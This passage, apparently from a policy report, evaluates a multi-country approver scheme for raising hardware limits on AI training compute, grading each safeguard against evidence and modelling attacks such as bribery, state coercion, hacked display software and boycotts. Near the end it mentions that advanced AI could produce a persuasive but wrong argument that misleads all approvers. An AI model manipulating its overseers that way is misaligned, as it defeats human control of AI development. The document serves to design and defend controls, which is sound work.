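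| Part of the design | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Central pay and random rechecks | Duflo and colleagues' new rules for auditors cut false pollution readings by about 80% | Field trial |
| Random draw | Random assignment was one part of the same trial | Theory, with indirect support from a field trial |
| Separate votes without discussion | Officials in Horten's game agreed on bribes more often when they could chat | Laboratory |
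| Fixed, staggered terms | Separating bribers from familiar officials cut corrupt decisions by two-thirds in Abbink's game | Laboratory for changing partners, judgement for staggering |
| Separate institutions and countries | One company's systems gave thieves all five approvals at Ronin | Case record |
| Public log | Google found Symantec's improper certificates in public logs | Case record |
| Independent displays | Bybit's three approvers relied on the same altered software | Case record of the problem, judgement on the remedy |
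| Signal for coerced approvers | Random noise brought out more complaints in Boudreau and colleagues' factory survey | Theory, with indirect support from a workplace experiment |
| Secretly uneven scrutiny | Ortner and Chassang's model | Theory |
| Waiting period | Spare time rescued two of the internet's root key ceremonies in 2020 | Judgement |
| Stricter rule for changing approvers | Arithmetic | Judgement |
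| Stop by two of five | NIST's warning about waiting for a second person in an emergency | Judgement |

The field trial is the best evidence here, but it only partly applies to overrides. The Indian engineers could check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it, but nobody can check by measurement whether raising a limit was wise. Rechecks could still establish whether the safety tests took place and whether an approver had read them.

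The ban on discussion is counterintuitive, because approvers who talk can warn one another. The 30 days of public questions are meant to preserve that benefit, since the log shows objections to everyone and keeps a record of them. In Schikora's experiment, most reluctant officials gave in after a second vote or a private chat, and this procedure allows neither.

### Four attacks

The best time to bribe approvers is probably after the draw, when the nine names are known. The attacker then has three days to approach strangers in nine countries. If each has a one-in-three chance of agreeing, the chance that at least six agree is about 4%, and the chance that all nine do is one in 19,683. Even if at least six agree, one to three people will usually have refused, and they have 30 days to report the attempt before the limit changes. These figures assume that approvers decide independently, which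 people in laboratory experiments often didn't do. A patient attacker could also befriend approvers years ahead, which the fixed terms are meant to make harder.

The other attacks can be compared by counting how many of the nine approvers each one captures:

| Attack | Approvers captured | Can it loosen the limit? | Can it block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government gives its approver orders | 1 | No | No |
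| A whole bloc gives orders | 3 | No | No, if the other six all approve |
| Hackers alter one version of the reading device | 3 | No | No, if the other six all approve |
| A bloc gives orders and also hacks one version | 5 | No | Yes |
| Two blocs act together | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hackers alter two versions | 6 | Yes, if nobody notices in time | Yes |

Spreading the three versions of the reading device across the blocs defeats a bloc that also hacks one version. The hacked version reaches one approver in each bloc, but the attacking bloc already controls its own approvers, so it gains only two more, for a total of five. If each bloc used a single version, the attacker could hack another bloc's version and reach six.

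Orders from a government are hard to resist, so it is realistic to count each country as one vote. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with several representatives would force them to vote together. The coercion signal lets an approver secretly object to an order while publicly obeying it, but only an approver who disagrees with the order will use it.

Hackers who alter two versions of the reading device also have to avoid detection for a month while the true text sits in the public log. Bybit's thieves, by contrast, had to deceive three people for only a few minutes. But the log helps only if someone reads it, and Cloudflare missed false certificates for its own service for more than a year. Someone should be paid to compare each update with what the approvers believe they signed.

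If one bloc boycotts, the other six approvers must all vote yes. If each is away 10% of the time, a three-day vote would fail 47% of the time because someone was missing, so the rules should extend the deadline when approvers are absent. A fourth boycotter would block the change, but the chips would keep running under the old limit. A longer boycott does more damage because the remaining 18 approvers can't reach the 19 votes needed to replace the missing bloc, so its seats stay vacant. Removing any institution after a year's absence would solve this, but it would also reward a government for arresting its opponents' approvers.

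### Where it still fails

Two blocs that agree can raise the limit over the third's objections. A major state might refuse to join on those terms, but giving it a veto would let one government block everything. The choice depends on which failure the participants fear more, so more arithmetic won't settle it.

Approvers may also make the same mistake for the same reason. If all nine rely on one laboratory's safety tests, whoever falsifies those tests controls the vote without having to corrupt an approver or tamper with a key or screen. A persuasive but wrong argument could also mislead all nine, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that advanced AI could produce one. Commissioning two or three separate safety assessments would help only if the assessors used different data and methods.

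Other attacks, such as breaking open the enclosure, bypass the approvers. An attacker with a computer powerful enough to forge the approvers' signatures could meet any threshold, so Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

The procedure is also too slow for a real emergency that requires more computing, such as a sudden need to train a system to defend against a new cyberattack. Every applicant, honest or not, would soon try to use a fast route for exceptions, and would have a reason to exaggerate the emergency. If governments want such a route, the safest version would probably approve one training run at a named data centre, with inspectors present, and leave the general limit unchanged.
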